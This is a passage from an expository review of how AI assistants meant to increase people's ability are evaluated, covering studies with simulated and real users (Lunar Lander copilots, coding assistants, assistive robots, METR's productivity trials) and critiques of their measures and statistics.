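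This probably explains some very high acceptance rates. The simulated programmer accepted 67% of suggestions from the empowerment assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B. Real programmers in the same paper accepted about 8%, although they used a version set to make longer suggestions.

Ellis and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, as the programmer. Both programmers worked on the same 554 problems, with assistants based on three smaller models. The table gives the success rates with the empowerment assistant and with the best alternative.

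| Programmer | Assistant based on | Empowerment | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% (trained to suggest 20 tokens) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% (trained to suggest 10 tokens) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% (trained to suggest 10 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% (untrained) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% (untrained, cut off at 10 tokens) |
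| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% (untrained, cut off at 10 tokens) |

The empowerment assistant came first in all six comparisons. Its smallest lead, two percentage points, is about one standard error, but the others are much larger. This is fairly good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a particular simulated programmer.

The order of the other assistants did depend on which model simulated the programmer. The runner-up was always an assistant trained to suggest a fixed amount of code when Gemma was the programmer, and always an untrained one when Llama was. Acceptance rates changed even more. For all three base models, Gemma accepted the empowerment assistants' suggestions more often than those of untrained assistants cut off at 10 tokens. Llama did the opposite for all three, accepting 32% to 49% of suggestions from the empowerment assistants and 54% to 60% from the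 untrained ones. Ranking the assistants by acceptance rate would therefore have produced a different winner in each experiment.

As with the cooks, the comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it shows which assistants were better than others but not whether any was better than no assistant. The plain Lunar Lander copilot made the noisy pilot fly worse, and an assistant that does such harm can still compare well with other assistants.

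The training data is also a problem, because the model that played the programmer wrote it. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on Codeforces solutions written by Gemma for the experiment in which Gemma played the programmer, and on a new set written by Llama-3.3-70B when they repeated the experiment with Llama in that role. The assistants could therefore learn the programmer's variable names, preferred functions and way of laying out loops. Their suggestions would then often be what the programmer was about to write anyway, which should raise the acceptance rate and make it easier for the programmer to continue from accepted code. A person with other habits would get less help from the same assistant.

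This could inflate both the pass rates and the lead over untrained assistants. It is a weaker explanation for the lead over the other trained assistants, because they learned from the same solutions and differed in how much of each solution they learned to suggest. With Llama as the programmer, those other trained assistants mostly did worse than the untrained ones, so familiarity with the programmer's habits can't have helped much on its own.

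Familiarity could still matter with the empowerment method. The assistant learns to stop where code becomes hard to predict, and a language model's code is probably easier for another language model to predict than a person's is. If so, the same rule would produce different suggestions for people. Ellis and colleagues changed the rule for their study with people, keeping text with a probability of at least about 6% instead of 80%, after participants in a pilot preferred this. A simple way to measure the effect of familiarity would be to train an assistant on Gemma's solutions and test it with Llama as the programmer, and vice versa.

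### How far simulated users are from real ones

Several studies from 2026 measured how much language models playing users differ from real users. The studies are most relevant to the programmer experiment and less relevant to pilots or cooks.

The most thorough comparison of simulated and real users is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer instead. Three people attempted each of 165 tasks, and 31 simulators attempted the same tasks with the same agent, so that only the customer varied.

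The customers simulated by GPT-4o were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than real people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15%. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight.

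These differences affected how often the agent succeeded. It succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues say that such simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". With four models trained specifically to behave like users or humans, the agent succeeded less often than with the real customers. These models tended to lose track of the task, so the lower success rates were probably not due to greater realism.

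An agent's score can also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept the agent fixed on the benchmark's shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. A gap of that size between two published scores is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better if the evaluators used different simulated customers.

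Simulated users can also differ from people in what they object to. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had simulators write the user's next message in real conversations where an AI assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its responses depended instead on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Such a simulator would catch many errors that a person would let through, and so make a careless assistant look better than it is. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to challenges and endorsements much as people did, so this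 is not a fault of language models in general.

For coding, the closest evidence is in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then gave the goals to 24 simulators. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two spreads are identical.

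On coding, the divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028, while for simulators it ranged from 0.246 to 0.608. On writing, it was 0.020 between real users and at least 0.411 for simulators. A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most realistic simulators on coding, rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives as real users do, but it was rarely terse and said thank you far too often.

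Larger models were not reliably more realistic. Llama-3.3-70B, which Ellis and colleagues used as their second programmer, had a divergence of 0.469 on coding, and 19 of the other 23 simulators were closer to real users. This is some reason to doubt that it behaved like a real programmer, although the real users in this comparison were chatting with an assistant rather than accepting suggestions in an editor.

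Asking the simulator to behave more like a person may not fix these problems. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, telling a model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get annoyed at errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty in 13% of its turns, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. Its score on an overall index of similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

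Retraining the simulator seems to work better than prompting it. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, studied simulated users of a conversational search engine. By default, their simulator wrote messages of 37.5 words on average, compared with 12.8 for real users. None of the prompts they tried came close to fooling a classifier for detecting simulated messages. After they fine-tuned a small model on real messages, the classifier did no better than guessing. Three people who read whole dialogues also failed to spot the fine-tuned simulator, though they almost always spotted the default one. The real users were the organisers of a research competition, who may not search quite as the public does.

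### Whether rankings of assistants survive

An overly cooperative simulated user can mislead even an evaluator who only wants to know which assistant is better, because it raises some assistants' scores more than others'. Suppose one assistant succeeds on 70% of requests, whether they are clear or vague, and another succeeds on 85% of clear requests and 50% of vague ones. With a simulated user that is always clear, the second assistant wins by 15 points. With people who are clear half the time, it loses, scoring 67.5% to the first assistant's 70%.

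Zhou and colleagues' human study can't show how often this happens, because all the people dealt with the same agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues did test a ranking. For each of three years of the search competition, they built twelve search systems and ranked them in two ways, by the simulated user's satisfaction with the results and by relevance judgements from the US standards institute NIST. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, was 0.66 for 2023 and 0.91 for each of the two later years. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so the rankings disagreed on about 11 pairs in 2023 and 3 in each of the later years.

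The ranking was less reliable for systems of similar quality. Among the six closest systems of 2023, τ was only 0.33. About a third of the pairs were in the wrong order, a result that could be due to chance. In 2024, τ was 0.87 even among the six closest. Simulated users can probably identify a much better search system, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on them to choose between two of similar quality.

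Even the good results leave open whether a ranking needs realistic behaviour. The simulated user's satisfaction came from a language model that read the search results and judged their relevance. Its judgments agreed with NIST's about as well when the researchers removed the simulated user's personality. This test compared two judgments of the same results, whereas in the pilot, kitchen and programming tests the partner's behaviour helped produce the outcome.

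When Zerhoudi and colleagues let the simulators write their own search queries, behaviour did matter. The researchers scored the search results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages come near the top. On the 2024 questions, real users' queries scored about 0.02 and the default simulator's about 0.15. The real user found nothing relevant on 86% of these questions. Among those, the default simulator found something relevant on 57%, and the fine-tuned simulator on 14%. Asking the default simulator to be brief removed only part of its bias. None of the simulators had a detectable bias on the easier 2023 questions, so the default one was most misleading on the questions where real users most needed help.

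That is worrying for tests of assistance, because assistance matters most to people who are struggling. It may be especially misleading for ability-based assistants. Part of their appeal is that they leave decisions to the person, but a simulated user that accepts whatever it is offered won't penalise an assistant that takes over.

Repeating a test with several simulators is of limited help because simulators tend to resemble one another. In 30% of Mehri and colleagues' comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than between any simulator and real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators use simulators for broad comparisons, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same. Du and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues followed their simulations with studies of 20 and 18 real users, respectively,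 but each study compared only two assistants.

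## Studies with real users

The two main tests of empowerment-based assistance with real users are Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander study and Ellis and colleagues' coding study. The empowerment assistant did better than the alternatives in both.

### Twenty people play Lunar Lander

The participants, aged 21 to 49, learned the rules and played 25 practice games. They then played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the empowerment bonus and one without it. The researchers didn't tell them how the copilots differed, and counterbalanced the order so that getting better at the game wouldn't favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot, and they kept training during play, so each participant ended up with their own versions.

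People landed successfully in 17% of games with the plain copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001). The empowerment bonus helped people nearly as much as it had helped the noisy simulated pilot, even though the copilots had trained with the laggy pilot, which gained nothing from it.

The standard deviation across participants was 9 points with the plain copilot and 7 with the empowerment copilot. Because 50 games is a small sample, luck alone would produce a spread of about 5 points with the plain copilot and 7 with the empowerment copilot. So differences between players seem to have mattered less with the empowerment copilot. Perhaps it helped weak players most, or perhaps it did more of the flying, and the published averages fit either explanation.

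Du and colleagues give no landing rate for people flying alone, so the 16-point gap measures the benefit of the bonus rather than of having a copilot. The plain copilot may have made some participants fly worse, as it did the noisy simulated pilot.

After playing, participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives the p-values corrected for the number of statements.

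| Statement | Empowerment copilot | Plain copilot | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It did not help enough | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
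| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

All seven averages favour the empowerment copilot, but only one difference is still significant after the correction. The correction multiplies each p-value by about seven, because asking seven questions gives seven chances of a significant result by chance. This is strict when the answers are correlated, as they probably were here. People clearly found the game easier with the empowerment copilot. They may also have felt more in control, though that doesn't mean they had more control. Even so, their average of 4.5 for the second statement means they leaned slightly towards agreeing that this copilot often overrode useful commands.

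The participants' comments help to explain these ratings. The empowerment copilot made the craft slower and steadier but weakened their control of the side thrusters. Most people could still steer well enough. The plain copilot steadied the craft only some of the time, and sometimes took over and flew away from the flags. Despite losing some sideways control, people on average rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot, presumably because their commands were more useful when the craft wasn't tumbling.

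People also said which copilot they preferred and which one they had been more successful with. Their answers to the two questions were nearly the same (Cronbach's α, which measures how well answers to different questions agree, was 0.96). The most common answer was 7, the most favourable to the empowerment copilot, but the mean was only 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2. This is about two standard errors above the neutral answer of 4, so the preference is much less certain than the difference in landings. With a spread that wide, some people must have answered below 4, in favour of the plain copilot. Given how many more landings people made with the empowerment copilot, some of them probably didn't notice that they were doing better.

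The paper's reviewers at the NeurIPS conference raised two other problems. One doubted that Du and colleagues' copilots learned anything from 50 games with people after 500 with a simulated pilot. Participants thought that both copilots improved, but the participants were improving too, and a player can't easily tell their own progress from the copilot's. The reviewer suggested comparing the copilots with their earlier, pretrained versions, which would have helped. Another reviewer pointed out that in both the gridworld and Lunar Lander, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. Lunar Lander suits the method because a steady craft is useful wherever the flags are.

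### Eighteen programmers and two assistants

Ellis and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of two Python problems. In one, the program moves a player around a grid and reports the player's position, or that the player has fallen into lava. In the other, it simulates a keyboard with special keys, such as one that doubles every consonant until the user presses it again.

Participants first worked on a problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then worked on the same problem for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, noting what they liked and disliked. One was the empowerment assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, set to make the longer suggestions that people in a pilot study had preferred. The other was the untrained Llama model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The study was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

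| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 (78%) | 4 (22%) | 0.015 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 (61%) | 7 (39%) | 0.24 |
| People who said they deleted less of its work | 17 (94%) | 1 (6%) | 0.00007 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
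| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 | |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | |

The p-value of 0.015 is the chance that at least 14 of 18 people would choose the empowerment assistant if everyone chose at random. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of the other assistant doubles the p-value to about 0.03. The preference is probably real, but with only 18 participants, the true share who prefer the empowerment assistant could be anywhere from just over half to more than 90%. At least three participants preferred the empowerment assistant even though they thought the other assistant's suggestions were more relevant.

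Ellis and colleagues think people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. A simpler explanation is that this assistant interrupted them less. The untrained assistant made 60% more suggestions, and they were nearly twice as long, so participants had about three times as much suggested text to look at. Since they rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant, most of this text was a distraction. Including one of the assistants trained to make short, fixed-length suggestions would have helped separate the benefit of stopping at the right place from that of stopping early.

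Suggestion length also complicates the figures on deleted text. For each suggestion they accepted, people deleted an average of 22% of the length of a typical suggestion from the empowerment assistant, compared with 16% for the untrained assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people kept a smaller share of the text they accepted from the empowerment assistant. They still deleted less of its text overall, roughly 160 characters per person compared with 265, and this may be what they noticed.

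The p-value for acceptance needs more caution than the one for preference. The 18 participants received nearly 10,000 suggestions, and suggestions to the same person aren't independent, because some programmers accept far more than others. Ellis and colleagues describe no adjustment for this, and a one-sided test that treats every suggestion as independent gives about the same p-value as theirs. Everyone used both assistants, which reduces the problem because a person who accepts a lot raises both rates. But people can also differ in which assistant they accept more from, and if that doubled the uncertainty, the difference would no longer be significant. Comparing each person's two acceptance rates would have been safer.

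A bigger gap is that the study doesn't show whether people wrote better programs. Participants could run test cases and handed in their code at the end, but Ellis and colleagues don't report how many people solved the problem or how long they took.

Completion figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, because each person tackled the same problem three times, always working alone first. Anyone who solved it alone mostly had to write the solution out again with the assistants. Randomising the order of the assistants makes the comparison between them fair, but comparing them with no assistance would not have been fair. The repetition may also have affected the preferences, since a programmer who already knows what to type is probably more annoyed than usual by a long suggestion for something different.

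### The researchers chose the goals

Neither study observed people pursuing goals of their own. The Lunar Lander players had to land between two flags, and the programmers had to solve an assigned problem.

Assigning goals makes scoring much easier, because the evaluator knows what counts as success and can compare everyone's results. But it leaves much of the purpose of ability-based assistance untested, because the instructions ruled out people with other goals. A player who wanted to see how fast the lander could cross the screen would have found the steadier copilot a nuisance, and a programmer trying to learn Python might have wanted to write the obvious parts herself.

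People also change their minds, and they give up on things that turn out to be too hard. An assistant can influence both decisions, but a participant with an assigned goal has little reason to do either. Some researchers script the change instead. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), participants steered a robot towards one of three pieces of stationery, and when it crossed a certain line they heard an instruction to switch to another. This tests whether the robot can adapt to a new goal, but not whether it affects which goals people choose.

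Keeping the list of tasks from the assistant doesn't solve the problem either. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* had no such list, but the researchers had designed every task that the 12 participants carried out. Eleven of the 12 preferred this robot to three alternatives, including plain joystick control. Participants succeeded about as often and took about as long with the plain joystick, but the robot's assistance reduced the time they spent steering. How much this helps depends on whether they would rather steer themselves, and people may well care more about that when the task is their own.

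### What a study of people's own goals would need

Researchers would need to record what each person wanted before the assistant could influence it. Participants could list several things they would like to do and what would count as having done each one, and the researchers could hide the list from the assistant. Without this record, someone who had meant to cook dinner but ended up with a sandwich might say only that the sandwich was fine, and the researchers wouldn't know about the dinner. Participants should be free to revise their lists, but the researchers would have to ask why, to distinguish goals dropped for something better from goals dropped because the robot was in the way.

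A fair comparison would be harder to make. One person's goals may be much more difficult than another's, and people often can't pursue the same goal twice without learning from the first attempt. Researchers could instead randomly assign each goal on a person's list to be pursued with or without the assistant. Differences in difficulty would then tend to even out, but only with many goals. If 20 people each listed ten goals, an assistant that raised the success rate from 50% to 65% would produce a difference of only about two standard errors, even if the goals were independent. By comparison, Du and colleagues' 20 participants played 1,000 games with each copilot.

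Satisfaction is worth measuring, but it can't replace a record of what people set out to do. It would be easier to let people use the assistant as they like and just ask whether they were satisfied, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

People's lists will also reflect what they are used to being able to do. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed how people's use of language models changes over time and found that habits tend to persist, so users may not discover more useful tasks on their own. An assistant meant to widen what people can do might make something new possible that nobody thinks of trying in the first week, and a short study would give it no credit for that. Participants would probably need weeks or months with the assistant, and a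 chance to add to their lists along the way.

### Recent studies that let people choose

Some studies from 2026 partly address this problem. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot with an arm in the home of a man who uses a wheelchair. He picked two tasks that he would most enjoy help with: pouring water into a glass and putting a straw in it, and plugging in his wheelchair to charge. He completed each task in all three attempts, averaging 133 seconds for the first and 35 for the second.

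Scheidemann and colleagues also asked him whether he would prefer help from the robot or from a person, and for both tasks he gave the middle rating. The question is useful because the realistic alternative to a robot is often a carer rather than another robot. But he steered the robot himself throughout the two tasks he had picked, and the researchers chose the tasks in which the robot found its own way to an object. The tasks he picked therefore tested the robot and his skill with it, which he had built up over about 40 hours of training for a competition. They provide little evidence about the automated help.

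The same thing happened in a longer study, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), which ran for 12 days in the home of a man who controlled a robot through sleeves that detect electrical signals from the forearm muscles. He suggested one of the 11 tasks, photographing his aquarium while the robot held his tablet.

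The researchers chose the other tasks, based mostly on earlier interviews with people who have quadriplegia or use robotic arms. Such interviews are a sensible way to find goals that many people share, such as drinking from a cup, but one task was to wipe five pieces of red tape off a table. Yang and colleagues tested the robot's automatic alignment, which helps line up the arm with an object, on a cup, a lid and a can of energy drink. Again, the user chose the aquarium goal, but the researchers did not use it to measure the benefit of this assistance.

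People's own goals should be easier to study with language models, since many people already use them for work. In *Conversations in Space* (2026), 24 people tried a new interface for language models over five days. They completed one assigned task and then used the interface for their own work.

Confidentiality can restrict who takes part in a study. *Promptile* (2026) tested a tool for reusing old prompts and recruited only students, because professionals' prompts often contain material under non-disclosure agreements. The researchers settled for assigning a kind of task that the students often did anyway, reading academic papers with the help of a language model.

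None of these studies tested an assistant trained to increase people's ability. Ellis and colleagues' assistant would be a good candidate because it doesn't need a description of the task. Programmers could use it on their own projects for a few weeks. Each morning, they would write down what they hope to finish, and a coin toss would decide whether the assistant is on that day. The researchers could collect these notes, along with counts of accepted and deleted text, without seeing the code.

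## Task success, control and the feeling of control

Most of the tests so far scored an assistant by how often people succeeded with its help, and some also asked people what they thought of it. These are two of the six things that an evaluation may measure:

- Task success is how often the person reaches the goal.
- Effort is what this costs the person in time, movement, reading or strain.
- Actual control is how far the outcome depends on what the person does.
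- Perceived autonomy is how much control people say they had.
- Preference is which assistant they would rather use.
- Unaided ability is what they can do later, without the assistant.

Actual control is easy to confuse with success, since someone who gets what they wanted may seem to have brought it about. An evaluator can tell the two apart by having the person try for a different outcome. If a pilot steers to the left of the flags and the craft still lands between them, the pilot did not control where it landed. Empowerment and related quantities measure control more generally.

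Any two of the six can come apart. Four imaginary copilots are enough to separate every pair:

| Copilot | Task success | Effort | Actual control | Perceived autonomy | Preference | Unaided ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the pilot, who notices | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Ignores the pilot, who doesn't notice | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Lets the pilot crash, then explains why | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
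| Lands wherever the pilot points | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Bad |

The first copilot ignores the pilot and lands the craft perfectly, which leaves the pilot feeling useless. The second also ignores the pilot, but happens to do roughly what the pilot is attempting, so the pilot works hard, enjoys the flight and feels in control without having any. The third is an instructor. Its pilots find the lessons exhausting and would rather fly with a different copilot, but they learn to land. The fourth flies to whatever spot the pilot points to on a map, so the pilot gets there with almost no effort but never learns to fly.

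### When people want less help

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. They tried two kinds of assistance, both of which used the joystick movements to guess which object the person wanted. One helped only when the robot's hand was close to an object. The other helped from the start, moving in directions that suited all the likely objects.

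People picked up the objects faster with the early help (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). They also knew that they were faster. But they felt more in control with the late help, and tended to prefer it. On a scale where 1 meant preferring the late help, 7 the early help and 4 neither, the average answer was 2.9. This is about two standard errors from neutral, but the difference was not significant in the researchers' test. One participant recognised that the early help was faster but disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

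The joystick recordings suggest why people disagreed. Some who liked the early help let the robot do most of the work and only corrected it. Those who preferred the late help often pushed against the robot, though at least one of them still finished faster with the early help. Task success could not differ in this study, because the researchers discarded the failed grasps, only two with each system, and had people try again.

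An earlier study found a similar preference among people with spinal cord injuries, who used a robot arm over three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out, however, that manual control took these users about as long as full automation.

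Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, varied the amount of help directly. Twenty-four people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can, and the arm moved in the direction

α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command).

When α is 0, the person steers alone. When α is 1, the robot sets the direction, and the person controls only whether it moves and how fast. Participants tried five values of α without knowing which was which, and rated four statements about their sense of agency, such as whether the arm moved as if it were obeying them. Ratings of all four fell as α rose, while the arm's path tended to get shorter.

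The correlation between people's average rating and path length was 0.52. Because α affects both, this doesn't show that feeling in control leads people to take longer paths. People's feelings were also accurate here, since a higher α gave them less say over where the arm went.

Perceived control doesn't always rise or fall with actual control. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which automation increased people's sense of agency, including one in which people credited themselves with improvements that came from the assistance, even though they knew they were being assisted. Something similar may have happened in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, where people rated their control higher with the copilot that weakened their side thrusters. Questionnaires alone therefore can't show how much control people had. Psychologists also ask people to estimate the delay between their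 action and its effect, which people tend to underestimate when they caused the effect. This method can detect a feeling of control that people may not report, but it doesn't measure actual control either.

Collier and colleagues also let participants set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was about 0.5 in 54% of trials, about 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials people didn't move it during the task, so many may have accepted the default. The researchers had also told participants that time didn't matter, which removed one reason to want more help.

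Other studies found that people clearly wanted help. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people without disabilities used a robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, and a pretrained AI model shared control of the arm. The model alone succeeded 8.3% of the time and people alone 34.5%. Together they succeeded between 64.3% and 77.4% of the time, depending on how the system combined their commands. People rated their workload at 53.8 out of 100 when working alone and between 36.2 and 41.2 when sharing control, and nobody ranked working alone first.

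The method with the highest success rate also got the most first-place votes, six of 13. It lets the model move the arm only while the person isn't steering, so people can take control at any moment. Mixing the two sets of commands equally did less well in a simulated version of the study with 14 people, where success was 44%, the same as without help, and people found the work slightly harder. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task required people to keep pushing against the model.

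In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people chose among several ways of controlling a robot. Only one preferred direct control for putting things on shelves, and only two preferred it for sorting. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited use of their arms rated how much automation they wanted, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The answers peaked at 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants agreed that some automation would be useful, but they cared about staying independent of technical devices.

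People may care more about keeping control when they can already do the task. In the 2015 study, participants nearly always succeeded with either system, so the extra help only saved time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people working alone failed about two times in three. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues also cite an experiment with 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred keeping control to performing as well as possible. An evaluator who reports only the success rate will recommend the wrong assistant to such people.

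### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

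Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small. But even if it was only 2%, the developers overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points. They were experts on familiar projects and had just worked both with and without AI, so one might have expected them to notice that AI was not saving them time.

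In February, METR (2026) published an update based on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers with newer tools. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

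METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say how much more.

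The slowdown measured in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what current tools do, but it is still good evidence that people's impressions of an assistant can be badly wrong. METR knew of no other study that had compared developers' impressions with experimental results on the same measure for the same people.

The update also reveals a problem with testing a popular assistant by randomly taking it away. The more people like the assistant, the less willing they are to take part, or to submit the tasks on which they expect it to help most. A trial in which programmers use Ellis and colleagues' assistant only on randomly chosen days could have the same problem. Refusing to work without an assistant shows a strong preference for it, but not how much faster it makes people or whether they have become worse at working alone.

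Surveys avoid this problem but rely on respondents' impressions, which the 2025 trial gave reason to doubt. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

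METR examined seven people who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. It could see published work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

### The discounted pass rate

Reporting several measures makes it harder to decide which assistant is best, so evaluators sometimes combine them. Ellis and colleagues combined success and effort in their coding test. They saw problems with using either the acceptance rate or the success rate alone. A programmer may accept a suggestion that looks good but contains a bug. A programmer who rejects every suggestion may still solve the problem, which makes a useless assistant seem helpful.

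Their discounted pass rate gives each attempt the score

C × 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

where C is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. Tokens read are the pieces of suggested code that the programmer has to check, and tokens written are those that the programmer adds. The assistant's overall score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a programmer writes a correct program with each of two assistants. The first makes long suggestions, so the programmer reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200. The exponent is 100 + 100 = 200, and the score is about 0.82. With the second assistant, the programmer reads 300 tokens and writes 400. The exponent is 30 + 200 = 230, which gives a lower score, about 0.79.

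If reading is more tiring than Ellis and colleagues assumed, and its weight is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the exponents become 400 and 290, the scores become about 0.67 and 0.75, and the second assistant scores higher. The order changes when the weight on reading a token is about 29% of the weight on writing one. Ellis and colleagues set it at 20%, reasoning that checking code is often easier than writing it. That is a sensible reason to give reading the smaller weight, but it doesn't determine how much smaller. They could have estimated the ratio by timing people as they check and write code.

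The exact weights probably didn't affect most of the results in the simulated test. The assistants trained for empowerment also came first on the discounted pass rate, and several had won by a wide margin on plain success. The simulated programmer could write at most 500 tokens of its own code, so this writing could never lower a correct program's score by more than about 22%. The weights matter more when two assistants have similar success rates, which is when an evaluator is most likely to want a tiebreaker.

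Failed attempts score zero regardless of effort. An assistant that makes someone read 10,000 tokens before they fail gets the same score as one that lets them fail quickly, although most people would much prefer the second.

The formula also does not measure control. Someone who writes a correct 400-token program by hand scores about 0.82. If an assistant suggests the whole program and the programmer reads and accepts it, the score is about 0.96. The discounted pass rate therefore favours an assistant that writes everything, provided the program is correct, whereas Ellis and colleagues wanted one that leaves important decisions to the programmer. This conflict hardly arose in their tests because the small models they used could seldom have written a whole correct program. With a stronger model, the score could reward the behaviour that the training was meant to prevent.

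### Grading support for agency

Two recent benchmarks measure how well language models support people's agency. Both grade each written response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

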